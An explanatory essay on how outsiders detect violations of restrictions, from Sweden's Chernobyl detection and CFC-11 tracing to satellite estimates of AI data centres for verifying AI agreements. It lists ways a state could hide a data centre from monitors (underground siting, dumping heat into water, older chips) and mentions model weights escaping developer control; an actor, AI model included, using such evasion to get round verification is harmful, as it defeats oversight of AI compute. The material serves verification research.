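# Who besides the operator can detect violations of a restriction, and which monitoring arrangements work: from chemical treaties to AI

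## What an outsider needs in order to detect a violation

Compliance monitoring means checking whether a company or state obeys a restriction on what it may do. Such restrictions cover making ozone-destroying chemicals, handling uranium and plutonium, industrial pollution, company accounts and, more recently, the most powerful AI chips. The company or state usually knows before anyone else whether it has broken the rule, and it has the least reason to say so. Violations therefore have to be detected by other people, who include scientists measuring from a distance, suppliers, inspectors, auditors, employees who come forward, and victims.

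Sweden's discovery of the Chernobyl accident shows how an outsider can detect what a government has not disclosed. A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it publicly until Monday evening. By then the Swedes had worked out most of what had happened. The chronology in the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) begins at about 10 a.m. on Monday, when the institute heard that workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant had set off radiation alarms at the gate after crossing open ground. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings or coming from the stacks. Soon afterwards a research centre 200 km down the coast also reported abnormal radiation.

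Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of very sensitive air filters, built to check compliance with nuclear test bans. It learned of the problem at 12:15 and immediately analysed the latest Stockholm filter. The proportions of radioactive isotopes pointed to a reactor accident. The weather service had calculated wind paths that morning, and they led back to the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m., this had ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites as candidates, including Chernobyl.

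Picking the right site out of the five was harder. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. Swedish officials asked Moscow whether any of its plants had leaked. The Soviet authorities said no, but their government announced the accident within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Cite Local Officials’ Misjudgment* (1986). Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented.

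The evidence is too thin to conclude that Sweden forced the announcement. In the minutes of that day's meeting of the Soviet leadership, which appear in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), nobody mentions the Swedish alarm, and several members want a quick statement for reasons of their own. One of them, Dobrynin, says the Americans will notice the explosion and the cloud anyway, so he at least assumed that silence would not keep the secret.

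### The terms

The operator is the company or state that carries out the restricted activity. An outside monitor is any other party that can observe a sign of a violation, whether or not monitoring is its job. The same roles apply to an accident that the operator might not admit, such as Chernobyl in 1986. Staff at the Forsmark plant in Sweden became outside monitors of Chernobyl, more than a thousand kilometres away, while screening their own colleagues for contamination.

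Leakage occurs when something restricted escapes from where the rules permit it, as when a gas escapes from a plant, a chip leaves its licensed site, or an AI model gets out of its developer's control. Diversion is deliberate leakage, in which someone sends legally made or sold goods to a forbidden user or use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, defines diversion more broadly for its most comprehensive agreements. In its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), diversion includes the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so missing plutonium counts even if nobody can show what it was for.

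Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a detected violation. At 12:15 on that Monday the Swedes had made a detection but had not yet attributed it. By 1 p.m. they had traced it to a country, but not yet to a plant.

Declared activity is what the operator has reported to the monitor, and undeclared activity is what it should have reported but did not. An inspector who counts every fuel rod at a declared reactor can confirm that the state's declaration is correct, but not that it is complete, because the count cannot reveal a second reactor that the state never mentioned. The IAEA's checks focused mainly on declared sites until undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in states that had accepted its full inspections. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its ability to verify completeness as well as correctness.

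An AI restriction may apply to hardware, an activity or a file. AI compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips do. It is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs as of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models.

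Data centres, training runs and copied model weights leave very different traces. A large data centre draws a lot of electricity and gives off heat. A training run happens inside the building, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to recognise an unauthorised run. Copied weights are a file, so there is nothing for a satellite or a customs officer to see.

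### Five conditions

For an outsider to bring a violation to light, and for anything to follow from it, five conditions have to hold:

- There is a sign of the violation that the operator cannot easily suppress.
- The outsider has access to that sign.
- The outsider has a reason to look.
- There is a safe way to report what he or she finds.
- Someone acts on the report.

An outsider needs a sign of the violation that the operator cannot easily suppress. Swedish filters detected the Chernobyl accident because the Soviet government, which could control its newspapers, could not stop the wind from carrying fallout abroad. Atmospheric scientists relied on the same kind of sign when they detected new emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas. An operator can still suppress most signs if it accepts the drawbacks. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each method of watching for secret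 data centres. A state could build underground, pump the waste heat into a large body of water, put the data centre inside a power plant, or use older chips to avoid attention at customs. Each of these adds expense or reduces performance, so a monitor gains something by making evasion harder even where it remains possible.

Sweden didn't need anyone to grant it access because the cloud crossed its border. More often somebody has to, and Wasil and colleagues sort their ten verification methods by the access they require. A government can use five of them without the suspected state's consent: satellite and other remote imaging, information from whistleblowers (insiders who report suspected violations), energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require the state to let inspectors in. The last two,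 tracking where chips are and having chips report forbidden uses, require agreed rules about the hardware.

Finland is the better example of why an outsider also needs a reason to look. *The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988) describes a Finnish research station where radiation exceeded the instrument's range at 15:50 Finnish time on Sunday, some nineteen hours before the news from Forsmark. The staff put it down to a malfunction. That evening a military station at Kajaani also recorded a rise, but nearby stations did not confirm it, and the military read it as a random fluctuation of the kind that melting snow often causes in spring. Radiation had also begun to rise on Sunday at some of Sweden's permanent measuring stations, but the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection began to collect their data systematically only on Monday morning,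 after the alarm at Forsmark. People had the sign and access to it, but lacked a reason to take an odd reading seriously. Victims rarely lack such a reason. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had one after the intrusion into its systems in July 2026.

People close to the operator tend to know the most, but they often take a risk by reporting what they know. Swedish government scientists took no such risk when they told their own government about fallout. According to minutes in the National Security Archive, Chebrikov remarked at the leadership's meeting that only a small circle of people knew about the accident. To get information from such insiders, Wasil and colleagues propose anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and payment for information that proves true. They concede that a determined violator might physically or digitally block its employees from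 reaching anyone, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a partial remedy.

Finally, somebody has to act. Sweden's radiation institute had an emergency plan and convened its task force within about half an hour of the first call. Finland also had good instruments and rules, but according to Sipponen, no single authority took responsibility for coordination, and each avoided interfering in the others' areas. Even the Swedes could act only at home, for instance by keeping cows off contaminated grass, and had no power over the plant.

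An outsider will miss the violation if any one of these five conditions fails. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

### Combining methods and sampling at random

Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a violation of a given size within a given time. For example, a monitor who would surely notice a thousand smuggled chips within five years may well miss fifty within a month.

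Suppose three methods of detection work independently, with probabilities p1, p2 and p3. A violation escapes only if all three miss it, so the chance that at least one catches it is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3).

If three independent methods have a 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 chance of detecting a violation, the chance that it escapes all of them is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The combined chance of detection is therefore 0.79, well above that of any single method. This is the reasoning behind the "Swiss cheese" model that Wasil and colleagues appeal to, in which each layer has holes but the next layer covers them.

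The overall detection chance of 0.79 assumes that the three methods work independently. But customs records and financial monitoring both look for purchases of chips, so a state that makes its own chips may evade both. If a fifth of violators can hide from all three methods, and the average success rates stay at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the methods must be doing better against the other four-fifths (0.375, 0.5 and 0.625), but the overall chance of detection falls to about 0.71. If half of all violators can hide, it falls to 0.5, the same as the best method alone. A fourth method with the same blind spot would then add nothing, but even a weak one that looks for something else would help.

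Where there are too many items to examine, monitors check a random sample. If a fraction f of the items is bad, the chance that n checks find at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of items are defective, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one item in a thousand is defective, the chance falls to about 26%. These figures assume a large population and inspectors who always recognise a defective item when they check it. If inspectors recognise only 60% of them, the 95% drops to about 84%. The IAEA therefore distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it, and counts a defect as detected only when both happen.

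Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency decide what chance of missing a violation they will tolerate, then calculate how many items to check. The formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where N is the number of items, β is the tolerated chance of a miss, and D is the smallest number of items a violator would have to tamper with to get what it needs. The agency's benchmark for plutonium is 8 kg, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of someone making a bomb. In a store of 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, a diverter would have to empty eight to get that much. Inspectors would have to check 251 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the eight, or 83 for a 50% chance. Violations concentrated in fewer items are much harder to find by sampling. If each container held 4 kg, the diverter would need to empty only two,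 and inspectors would have to check 684 for the same 90% chance.

All of this assumes that the operator cannot predict or doctor the sample. The IAEA lists some ways an operator might try this, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site for the inspection.

### False alarms

When violations are rare, even a good test produces more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites are in violation, and a test detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It will flag 9 violators and about 100 innocent sites, so only about one in twelve flagged sites is in violation.

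The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical lie-detector screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The example assumes a test more accurate than the research supports. When the test is set to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom 8 are spies. Raising the threshold for failing someone cuts the number who fail to 41, but 8 of the 10 spies then pass. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so a monitor needs a better test or a second one to reduce both.

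A second test removes most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the 109 flagged sites go through another test of the same quality, about nine remain, and eight of those are real violators. The National Research Council notes that medicine often follows a positive screening with a more accurate and usually more invasive test, but that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. It recommends that agencies treat a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against the employee. An alarm about a data centre or a chip shipment should be handled the same way, so someone has to fund the follow-up.

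The Finnish staff who missed the signal in their readings had made a reasonable guess, because most odd readings in a Finnish spring come from snow or faulty instruments. It took more readings from other places to show that the guess was wrong.

### When detection deters

Monitoring can also prevent violations, provided that operators expect to lose by them. In the simplest version, the one economists of law enforcement start from, a violation does not pay if

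detection probability × penalty > gain.

Suppose a violation is worth $100 million to a company. If the chance of detection is 79%, a penalty above about $127 million is enough to deter it. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, which many companies could not pay. Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay achieves little.

The formula overstates how well most real arrangements deter violations, because detection alone doesn't penalize the operator. Somebody must also attribute the violation and impose the penalty. If each of those steps succeeds half the time, the probability falls from 0.79 to about 0.2, and the penalty has to exceed $500 million. Improving attribution or enforcement may then deter violations more cheaply than buying better sensors.

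Deterrence depends on what operators believe about monitoring as well as on what it can detect. The IAEA expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The National Research Council thought polygraph screening might deter some spies simply because people believe it works, and warned that officials who share this belief may relax their other precautions.

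Some gains from a violation also can't be reversed, such as a finished bomb or a copied set of model weights, so a later penalty may come too late. The IAEA decides how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect a diversion of nuclear material by estimating how long a state would need to turn it into weapon components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

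## Measuring emissions from outside the plant

Swedish scientists traced the Chernobyl fallout to the Soviet Union within hours. Tracing the new emissions of CFC-11 took years, because the air everywhere already contained the gas and the violation only slowed the decline in its concentration.

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 in aerosols, refrigerators and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to end production in the mid-1990s and developing countries to do so by 2010. From 2006, governments reported production close to zero. Old foam and equipment still held more than a million tonnes of the gas, which was leaking slowly, so scientists expected emissions to shrink as that stock ran down.

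### How scientists noticed the new CFC-11

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports air measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017, although earlier projections showed the decline speeding up.

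The decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere can slow even if nobody is making the gas. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so the gas lasts longer if less air from below circulates up there. At scientific meetings in 2016, Montzka was still asking whether changes in circulation might explain the slowdown. Several observations then pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, as it would if factories in the north were releasing more. Other long-lived gases, which a change in circulation should also have affected, showed no change as large or as sustained. After 2012, autumn air rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to contain high levels of industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Wind calculations also led back to eastern Asia.

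Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year, or about a quarter. They warned that changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the increase. They thought old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to release its gas at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Unreported new production was the most likely explanation. When their paper appeared in May 2018, the extra emissions had lasted about five years.

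### From a concentration to an emission estimate

The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere changes each year by what people emit minus what sunlight destroys. Rearranging this gives

emissions = yearly change in the stock + stock ÷ lifetime,

where the stock is the total mass of the gas in the air and the lifetime is the average time it survives there. The treaty's scientific panel gives the necessary conversion in Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*: an extra 100 thousand tonnes, spread evenly, would raise the average concentration by 4.3 parts per trillion, or 1.9%. The whole atmosphere therefore holds roughly 5,300 thousand tonnes.

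With the 57.5-year lifetime that Montzka and colleagues assumed, about 92 thousand tonnes disappear each year. But the measured concentration was falling by only 1.0 part per trillion a year, equivalent to about 23 thousand tonnes. New emissions must have made up the difference, about 69 thousand tonnes a year. This rough figure is close to the 67 ± 3 thousand tonnes they estimated for 2014–2016 with a fuller model.

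Nobody knows the lifetime exactly. The same calculation gives 83 thousand tonnes for a lifetime of 50 years and 65 thousand for 60 years. A wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for all years in the same direction, so it has much less effect on the estimated increase from one period to the next.

The weather is a bigger obstacle to noticing an increase quickly. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, natural swings in atmospheric circulation typically shift a single year's emissions estimate by about 6 thousand tonnes, and sometimes by 10 thousand. After correcting for circulation, scientists estimate that emissions were 13 ± 7 thousand tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. In any one year, an increase of 13 thousand tonnes is barely distinguishable from the natural swings. Averaging over three to five years removes most of this variation, but the violation continues in the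 meantime.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

CFC-11 survives long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can't tell from the global average where it came from. To locate a source, they need frequent readings from a station close enough to detect its plumes before they disperse. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used readings from two such stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma on a small island in southern Japan.

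The calculation starts with the background level, which is the concentration in clean, well-mixed air far from any source. Scientists subtract it from each reading, and what remains must come from emissions nearby. They then use a computer model and weather data to trace where the air had been. The model also calculates how much a given rate of emission in each area the air crossed would have raised the reading at the station.

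The last step, inversion, calculates emissions from the readings. Suppose the air on Monday crosses only region A, and each thousand tonnes a year emitted there raises the reading by 2 parts per trillion. If the reading is 6 parts per trillion above background, region A emits 3 thousand tonnes a year. On Tuesday the air crosses both A and B, and each thousand tonnes a year adds 1 part per trillion if it comes from A and 2 if it comes from B. If the reading is 11 above background, A accounts for 3 of that and B for the other 8, so B emits 4 thousand tonnes a year.

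A real inversion uses thousands of readings and a map divided into many small areas. The measured air seldom crosses many of these areas, so the readings alone can't determine the emissions from every one. Scientists start with an estimate of emissions, based for example on industrial activity, and adjust it until the model agrees better with the readings. How much they adjust it depends on how uncertain the estimate, the readings and the model are.

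Most of the error comes from the wind model and almost none from the instruments. Scientists have trouble estimating the wind model's error, so four research groups analysed the Gosan and Hateruma data independently, using two wind models between them. All four found the increase in eastern China. Emissions there were 7.0 ± 3.0 thousand tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40–60% of the global rise to this increase. Other scientists found a similar increase with independent data from Taiwan.

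Later revisions put the increase at 7 ± 4 thousand tonnes and eastern China's share of the global rise at 60 ± 40%, or anywhere from a fifth to all of it. The evidence that emissions in eastern China rose is much stronger than the evidence for how much of the global rise they account for.

### Why the method stops at a region

"Eastern China" in these studies means nine provinces and cities with about 35% of the country's population. The largest increases in emissions there were around Shandong and Hebei. Scientists could not trace the emissions to a particular factory, because plumes from neighbouring sources blend on the way to the station and small errors in wind estimates shift the apparent source. Chipperfield and colleagues put the best resolution of such maps at tens to hundreds of kilometres.

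Even a more precise map would not have led straight to the producers, because CFC-11 mostly escapes where people make or use foam with it, which may be far from the plant that made the chemical. Two of the three illegal plants that China later reported finding were in Henan, which is not one of the nine provinces and cities. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* states that the measurements could not identify the industry responsible.

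The measurements helped separate new production from old leaks. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the bank of CFC-11 held in old foam across China was about 54 thousand tonnes in 2013. Eastern China alone emitted about 56 thousand tonnes over the next four years, so leaks could explain the emissions only if the old foam had released everything it held. The region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, also rose after 2012. This is only supporting evidence, because carbon tetrachloride has many other industrial sources. From this evidence, scientists inferred that somebody in eastern China had made between 74 and 165 thousand tonnes of unreported CFC-11.

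*Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, by Liu, Duan and colleagues, disputes the size of that estimate. They modelled how long buildings and appliances last in different places and what happens to the foam when people scrap them. In their model, old products could have produced some of the rise in emissions between 2014 and 2018, which would mean that others have overestimated unreported production. The objection is reasonable, since nobody knows well how much CFC-11 old products hold or how fast it leaks. But it concerns the amount of illegal production, and some did occur, because Chinese officials found people making CFC-11.

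### From a region to companies

Less than two months after Montzka's paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-governmental campaign group, named companies in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. Its investigators approached Chinese makers of foam and foam ingredients and, according to Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, bought samples online and tested them. Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* reported that the investigators contacted 25 producers and found 18, in ten provinces, using CFC-11.

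The companies also said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Yang recounts the EIA's theory that new building standards had increased demand for foam just as China began to phase out HCFC-141b, the substitute that many foam makers used. Air samples could not have revealed these reasons. But the 18 companies were the ones willing to talk, not a random sample, and the claim that most of the industry used CFC-11 rested on what traders told the investigators.

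Yang, who attended a treaty meeting that July, reports that China's delegates called the accusations by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) baseless and its methods of collecting evidence illegal, but praised the rigour of the atmospheric study. They also suggested that scientists could tell the countries concerned informally before publishing. That might speed up enforcement, but it would also give a government time to prepare a denial. China had checked 19 companies that the EIA named. *Illegal CFC-11 production*, an EIA report, describes a later embassy letter according to which officials found CFC-11 at one company and none at 12, and were still investigating six. Finding none weeks after the accusation does not establish what those 12 companies were using before it.

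China described what it did next in the *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated without editing. In July 2018 officials closed two illegal CFC-11 plants, one behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning and the other in an idle engineering works in Henan. They found a third in May 2019, hidden at a resin factory. Between August and October 2018 they inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $34,000 each, for using CFC-11.

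Officials found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three plants, less than 0.1% of even the lowest estimate of unreported production in eastern China. Earlier enforcement had done little better. China Daily reported 14 CFC-11 cases and 84 tonnes seized between 2010 and mid-2018. Outsiders detected the violation and located much of it, but very few of the people responsible appear in the public record.

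The Chinese government then began monitoring carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. The EIA thought that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized companies might have switched to CFC-11, too many to watch, but only 16 companies produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product. From June 2019, the environment ministry stationed teams at all 16 to track what they made, stored and sold. It also required makers to install meters that report output online. Ten makers of a related refrigerant set up a hotline offering 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information on illegal production, sale or use.

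### Whether detection stopped the violation

Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by 18 ± 6 thousand tonnes in 2019, to about their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China were 10 ± 3 thousand tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. Chipperfield and colleagues no longer expect a substantial effect on the ozone layer, as long as illegal production does not resume, although foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking it.

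The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, but part of the decline may have started earlier. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often produce along with CFC-11, dropped sharply after 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions declined from around 2017. If both reflect illegal production, production was already falling before anyone published the evidence in May 2018. The scandal probably still helped keep it from recovering. China also had a great deal to lose as the largest recipient of the treaty fund that pays for developing countries to switch chemicals. Yang reports that Japan warned that it might find the fund hard to support if illegal production continued.

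The rest of the global increase has no confirmed source. Stations can locate emissions only within about 1,000 km, so they cannot locate those from South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia. Chipperfield and colleagues report that a two-month series of flights over northern India in 2016 found emissions too small for India to be a main source, but few other regions have been studied even that closely. UNEP describes a 2022 analysis that pointed to western and tropical Asia as likely contributors, alongside eastern China. Emissions from a violator in an unmonitored region could still raise the global average, and scientists would then know that someone was violating the restriction but not where.

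The treaty's members responded by reminding one another of their duties to report production and combat illegal trade. They also asked their scientific panels how to close the gaps in monitoring. China, which had admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak", planned its own network, which would start measuring in 2022. Chinese stations would improve coverage, but the state under suspicion would control the instruments, and Gosan and Hateruma were useful partly because they were outside China.

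The same method has since exposed a problem with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a byproduct of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. China and India had reported destroying nearly all of theirs, which should have sharply reduced global emissions. Instead, atmospheric scientists reported in 2020 that emissions had reached a record of about 16 thousand tonnes in 2018. Yang notes that further detections in 2023 and 2024 have put China under suspicion again. HFC-23 is easier to investigate than CFC-11 was because most of it comes from a limited number of known factories, not hidden workshops, so investigators know whose declarations to check.

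### Sources that a satellite can pinpoint

Methane from oil and gas sites is even easier to trace. A leaking well or compressor stays in one place and is visible from above, like a data centre, and a large leak produces a plume that stands out from the surrounding air.

Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of the sunlight that the ground reflects, and satellites measure how much is missing. Some cover the whole planet daily with pixels several kilometres across, which is enough to show where to look. Others observe small areas in pixels a few tens of metres across, and analysts can often match the plume to a single piece of equipment. They then estimate the size of the leak as

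emission rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed ÷ plume length.

If a plume 1 km long contains 500 kg of extra methane and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the source emits about 1.5 kg per second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. An error of a third in the wind speed causes an error of a third in this estimate. Clouds block a satellite's view, water reflects too little light at most angles, and it misses small leaks. The satellite also records only the moment when it passes, so a repair crew may arrive to find that the release has stopped.

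UNEP launched its Methane Alert and Response System in late 2022 to put these observations to use. Analysts look for large plumes in satellite data, work out which site they come from, and notify the government and, where possible, the company. This takes days or weeks, whereas the CFC-11 emissions went unreported for five years. In the system's first two years, though, only about 1% of some 1,200 notifications drew a substantive response. By October 2025 UNEP had sent more than 3,500 alerts, and the response rate had risen to about 12%. The benefit of a response can be large. After UNEP's alerts, Algeria dealt with a leak in 2024 that archived satellite images showed had been running since 1999.

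UNEP can't make anyone reply. The United States tried to make replies mandatory with its Super Emitter Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2024. Outside groups can apply for certification to report oil and gas sites that release at least 100 kg of methane an hour. They must use approved remote methods, such as satellites or aircraft, and submit each detection within 15 days. The EPA reviews the report and passes it to the operator, who must start an investigation within five days and report back within 15. The certification and review are meant to filter out false alarms before an operator has to investigate them.

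The program has barely been tested. In 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, began to reconsider the methane rules and postponed the program's implementation until January 2027. Until then, certified groups can still detect plumes, but the program does not require operators to act on the findings.

### Monitors at the refinery fence

A 2015 EPA rule requires American oil refineries to measure their own emissions of benzene, which causes cancer, but gives them very little discretion over how they do it. Refineries must place sampling tubes around their boundary, at positions set by a standard method, and send them for analysis every two weeks. They report the results to the EPA, which publishes them, so neighbours and campaign groups can see the same figures as the regulator.

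For each two-week period, the refinery subtracts the lowest benzene reading on the fence from the highest. This excludes most of the benzene that blows in from elsewhere, much as scientists subtract the background level of CFC-11. If the difference averages more than 9 micrograms per cubic metre over a year, the refinery must find the cause and correct it.

The yearly average can also hide a large release. Suppose the difference is 5 micrograms in 25 of the year's 26 periods and 100 in the other. The average is about 8.7, so the very large release would not trigger any duty to act. Exceeding the limit is not itself a violation, and the EPA's inspector general found in 2023 that some refineries had stayed above it for months after first crossing it. The tubes also measure only benzene that passes near them at ground level along the fence, so they can miss plumes from tall stacks.

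## Finding and sizing data centres from outside

A large data centre takes more than a year to build and then stays where it is, whereas a methane leak may stop before a repair crew arrives. The data centre's chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat, so the site needs a strong power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, most of which stands outdoors.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, rows of backup diesel generators beside it, and a substation that connects it to the grid. American companies normally need air-quality permits for the generators. The permit applications are often public, and many contain blueprints, the number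 of buildings and the owner's name.

### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI finds possible data centres through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana that they had already identified. Once they find a site, the analysts look for permits and buy sharper images to confirm the details.

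To estimate a site's power, they count the cooling units and measure the fans. Specifications for hundreds of cooling products show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The power available to the computers is then

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 MW.

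The number of chips follows from the power:

chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead).

This second overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI uses a figure of 1.74 for some servers. At that overhead, if each chip uses 1 kW, a 100 MW site holds about 57,000 chips.

Often nobody has disclosed which chips a site contains, so analysts infer the type from estimates of what the owner bought shortly before the site opened. A wrong guess can greatly change the estimate of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing and, with Huawei's own chips, a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. With the mix of chips at Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, the same power would support about 200,000.

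The Horinger entry also shows how outsiders can tell that a building has started operating. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and a satellite image showed coloured streaks on some of its cooling fans, a sign that they were turning. For a later building, the analysts also relied on cars parked outside. Anyone watching the site had about 20 months' warning before the first chips ran, whereas atmospheric scientists could detect CFC-11 only after factories had released it.

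Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed at 100 MW would usually have between about 70 and 140 MW. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, their model gave between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted the model using those same cases, so it may be less accurate for new sites. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They are more confident in a figure when several kinds of evidence agree. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

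### How much the catalogue covers

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres began with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In November 2025 it covered about 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to an Epoch AI statement that Poliverso reproduced. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. At the end of November Epoch AI listed 99 sites, the largest being Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of computing power. By 3 December the estimated share had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

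The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI starts with the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and still has far more American sites than foreign ones. Some outsiders also have a commercial reason to look for data centres, even where no regulator does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions SemiAnalysis, which sells its own estimates to businesses.

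*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find the data centres that an international AI agreement would need to cover. It uses the older coverage figure, 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Its ownership figures are a better guide to how much could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, partly through the sales records discussed in the next section. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

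Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a very loose upper limit on the largest hidden data centre, because a million chips could instead be spread across a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Even the 15.7 million chips are not all at known addresses, since knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is.

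### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 MW, which is roughly what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. Below that, satellites may fail because the outdoor equipment is less distinctive and far more buildings have similar equipment.

A 10 MW data centre could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. It would need tall cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower of any kind.

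A 1 MW data centre, with about 1,000 H100-equivalents, can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, so someone looking for such a data centre by its chillers would have about 30,000 candidates per million buildings. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of packaged air conditioning that 43% of commercial buildings have, which raises the number of candidates to about 430,000 per million.

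There is little evidence for the 10 MW threshold, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one test, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025, of software that identifies data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The largest of those four was only 3.2 MW, so the test provides almost no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

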